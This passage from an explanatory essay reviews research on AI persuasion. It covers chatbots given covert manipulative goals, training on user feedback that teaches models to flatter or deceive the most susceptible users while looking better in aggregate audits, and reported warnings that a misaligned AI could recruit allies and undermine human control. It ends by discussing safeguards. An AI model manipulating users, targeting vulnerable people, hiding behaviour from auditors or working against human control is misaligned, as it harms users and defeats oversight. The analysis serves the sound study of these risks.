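Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A persuader who wanted a lasting change would probably have to keep talking to the target.

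### Chatbots with hidden aims

Information can explain why AI wins an open argument about policy. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation asked what happens when a chatbot has a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards, and instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative cues. Its success depended on the subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and gained petition signatures more often than the cards, but did not significantly increase donations.
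- In finance, where the model was most effective, both versions made people more likely to switch to the favoured fund and to stake a bonus on their choice. They did not significantly affect requests to see a professional adviser.
- In health, neither version significantly changed what people did. The version with only a covert goal strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards.

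The finance result may look worrying for Mara, but a possible innocent explanation is that people understood the funds better after asking questions than after turning over cards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison.

Instructing the AI to manipulate people produced many more manipulative cues in the policy conversations without significantly changing the results, but it did help on some other measures. In finance, it strengthened more people's preference for the fund they already favoured, and in health, it made more people switch to the other supplement. Without cue counts for finance and health, the researchers can't tell whether the cues produced those gains.

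Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer who tested a financial adviser only on British clients could easily misjudge its influence in India.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of plainly harmful hidden aims. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or relationships, each with one good option and three bad ones. One chatbot tried to help, another secretly promoted a bad option, and a third did the same but was also given a list of psychological tactics.

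In the financial problems, about 60 per cent of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot. The rate with the helpful chatbot was 28 per cent according to the paper's results section and 36 per cent according to its abstract, both well below 60 per cent. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative chatbots and 13 per cent with the helpful one.

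The chatbot with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics, such as charm and making the person feel good, and used guilt much less. This is the closest any of these experiments came to the adviser's compliment. But it was not measurably more effective at changing people's choices than the chatbot without the list. The tactics may even have exposed its ulterior motive. In the financial problems, 29 per cent of its users mentioned signs of one without being asked, compared with 13 per cent for the chatbot without the list.

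Most users of both still called them helpful. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial shifts, but Sabour and colleagues tested several traits, so this result could be partly chance. The choices had no real consequences, which may have made people more willing to follow advice. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a newer experiment, *Commercial persuasion in AI-mediated conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), as evidence that AI can also persuade people to buy things.

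### How training could find flattery by accident

In these experiments, someone told the model what to aim for. A developer could also produce manipulation by training a system on people's reactions. A common kind of training rewards a model for responses that score well but keeps it from straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ τ)

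Here τ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The formula has no term for flattery or motives, so if compliments earn higher ratings, training makes them more common regardless of why people like them.

The formula applies separately to each situation, so a model can learn to treat people differently if something they write reveals how they will react. Suppose an adviser compliments 5 per cent of its clients before training. Two clients in every 100 rate a compliment one point higher than a plain answer, and the other 98 rate it one point lower. With τ at 0.25, the trained adviser would compliment the two susceptible clients 74 per cent of the time and the others 0.1 per cent.

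The overall rate of compliments would fall from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent. An auditor who looked only at that rate would conclude that training had made the adviser less flattering, even though it had become far more flattering to the people most open to flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful answers. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training and a second model that judged the answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

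Simulated users are probably easier to tell apart than real ones, so the study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often commercial training does. More recently, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center, has raised concerns about current training. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that it produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. According to the published summary, penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. Something similar happened with some of Williams and colleagues' models.

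### The steps from a chatbot to a hidden motive

The worry about self-narratives needs several things to be true at once. Researchers have established part of each step:

| Step | What is known | What the worry assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships | They reveal enough to expose what their self-narrative leaves out |
| Memory | A system can draw on earlier conversations | Months of memory make it more persuasive |
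| Inference | Software can apply the manuals for implicit motives about as well as trained coders on whole sets of stories | Its scores identify one person's real motives |
| Optimisation on responses | Choosing replies by their predicted effect made AI more persuasive with real people, and training on feedback taught models to target simulated ones | Training on real people would find appeals to hidden motives |
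| Scale | Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week | Influence that works on a few people works on many, each in a different way |

The step about inference looks weakest, but an adviser trained on people's responses may not need it. If so, the worry depends mainly on memory and optimisation.

The larger gap in the evidence is the effect of an AI's memory of the person it is persuading. Giving an AI personal information in advance has added little to its persuasiveness so far, but those experiments used short profiles and single conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI may not be more persuasive than people the target already knows and trusts, such as friends and doctors. But an assistant that Mara has used for a year might come to have that trust too.

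Repeated conversations could also make up for the way each one's effect fades. In Hackenburg's earlier study of British politics, roughly 40 per cent of the change remained after a month. If one conversation a month moved someone by 12.9 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated change survived until the next, the total just after each conversation would level off at about 21.5 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, but people may well get bored or reach a limit on how far they will move. Nobody has tested the effect of repeated conversations over a year.

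### What more capable systems could add

Current experiments confine AI to one chat window. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a more capable system could also influence a target's close allies and nearly everything the target reads. Such a system could persuade two of Mara's friends that the fund was a clever choice, and she would then get the recognition she wanted from people she had known for years instead of from the AI.

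The essay also expresses doubt that true arguments would win in these conditions, because people tend to follow what everyone they trust believes. A second AI might not help if it wasn't able to notice the first one's lies. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, opposing influencers cancel each other out, but only because the target hears both.

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that an AI system trying to undermine human control could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut such a system down, he said, people in the street might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

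This kind of persuasion doesn't require hidden motives, because people with conflicting goals usually know what they want and an AI could offer it to them openly. Self-narratives might still affect who joined and why, since few people would want to think of themselves as helping a machine take power. But that is a guess about recruitment, and Christiano's argument doesn't depend on it.

Linch defines persuasion broadly, including abilities such as building relationships, capturing attention and starting new ideologies. By this definition, he places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. He gives more weight to AI's limited effects in the world than to its victories in experiments.

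### The missing effects

If AI persuades better than the best humans, its influence should be visible somewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the American midterm elections and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this and lost badly. The polls had underestimated the Democrats in key races by about four points, whereas a late swing produced by AI advertising should have favoured the Republicans.

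A few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is close to what the experiments tested. One reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 1,000 voters contacted, that is 17 replies and two or three long conversations. Foreign governments have had little more success. When OpenAI first reported on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five it described had gained a real audience, and some had their own accounts reply to their posts.

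Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants have agreed to pay attention, read long messages, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. They may also have weaker opinions than people who would refuse to take part.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Writing the messages costs almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon's earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, says that people are sceptical of political messages and rarely change deeply held views. He worries less about persuasion than about AI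 gradually wearing down trust in institutions.

Evolved wariness may also set a more fundamental limit on persuasion. People who believed whatever others told them would have been easy to exploit, so evolution should have made us fairly wary. *Risks from AI persuasion* discusses this argument, which would apply to flattery as much as to lies. Mara has presumably met flatterers before, and many people become suspicious when a compliment comes just before a price.

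These points make a strong case that AI will not soon talk whole electorates into new beliefs. They also fit the evidence on self-narrative, since people in the choice-blindness experiments often kept their vote even after defending someone else's answers.

### Influence that outsiders can't see

The missing effects are weaker evidence about assistants that people choose to use. A campaign has to interrupt a voter, but Mara opens the conversation herself, asks for advice and reads the answer, so reaching her costs nothing. *Risks from AI persuasion* also considers the possibility that persuasion depends on how much personal attention a persuader can give, which is scarce for humans and plentiful for AI.

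A user's conversations with a chatbot are also hard for anyone else to observe. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, her divorce and her debts. The hospital is short of staff, and she asks the chatbot whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate. If it nudged her towards accepting, no journalist or watchdog would see the message, and she might not recognise it as persuasion. The article also says that personalised content is 65 per cent more persuasive than other messages. The larger experiments on tailoring don't support that figure, but the point about privacy doesn't depend on it.

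Researchers can compare election results with polls, but they have no such public record of thousands of private decisions about work shifts, funds or marriages. Even if an assistant made its users noticeably more likely to buy a certain fund, only the company behind the assistant could easily compare them with similar people who had talked to a different version. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence that political advertising has little influence, but only weak evidence that the same is true of private advice.

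Experiments may also understate what an unscrupulous influencer could do. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The study's accounts did better than 98 per cent of ordinary users, whereas paid raters in OpenAI's tests had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, but the Reddit accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor, which ethical studies can't allow.

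Wariness gives people some protection, but it works best when they find out that they were wrong. Mara will trust the adviser less if he promises her a 10 per cent return and she gets 2, but if he tells her that she thinks for herself, no later event is likely to prove him wrong. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most people who had talked to a chatbot that had a harmful aim still found it helpful.

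The strongest evidence against large effects comes from a different setting than people's private use of assistants, which researchers would need companies' cooperation to study. None of this shows that assistants are manipulating people through their self-narratives.

### What safeguards can target

Developers and regulators can reduce the risk of manipulation by changing the conditions that make it profitable or easy, even if they don't agree on how to define it. These measures suit current systems but wouldn't contain an AI of the kind Byrnes describes.

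Assistants could be required to disclose who gains from a recommendation. The nurse should know that her employer supplies the chatbot, and Mara should know about the commission. Telling people only that they are talking to AI probably won't be enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not made messages less persuasive. Disclosing incentives also has limits. In Barron and Fries's experiment, it did not make investors' estimates more accurate on average.

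Rewarding a financial assistant for clients' understanding instead of sales or satisfaction ratings would be more effective, because it would remove the incentive. Testers could then look separately at how the assistant treats people who are lonely, anxious or eager for praise, since an average over all clients would have hidden the problem in the example above.

Limits on memory could keep an assistant from using what someone said in one setting to sell them something in another. Mara might want it to remember her savings goals but not the evening she admitted how much a friend's praise had meant to her. The same limits could also keep it from noticing that she is about to repeat an old mistake. At present they would probably reduce persuasion only slightly, because personal profiles have added little to its effect. They are a precaution against persuasion in long relationships with an assistant,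 which nobody has tested.

Software can also flag doubtful messages as they arrive. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract claims from conversations and check them against the web, and an assistant could do something similar for its users. Detecting manipulative tactics is harder, and a tool that looked only for the cues in Akbulut and colleagues' study would miss flattery. A simpler tool could mark sentences that describe the client instead of the product. It could point out that "this suits people who think for themselves" contains no information about the fund, without having to decide whether the sentence is manipulative.

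Limiting AI replies to human speed and length reduced their effect on opinions by 4.2 points, more than any other restriction in these experiments. A regulator could reasonably require this limit when AI is used to sell investments or win votes, though not for every task.

Finally, companies could run an experiment that outsiders can't, by randomly switching off an assistant's sales instructions in some conversations and reporting how much less people bought. This would measure the instructions' influence without anyone having to read private messages. There are also reasons besides privacy to keep such transcripts closed. The AI Security Institute withholds most of its own partly because conversations labelled with how much they changed someone's mind could be used to train a more persuasive AI.
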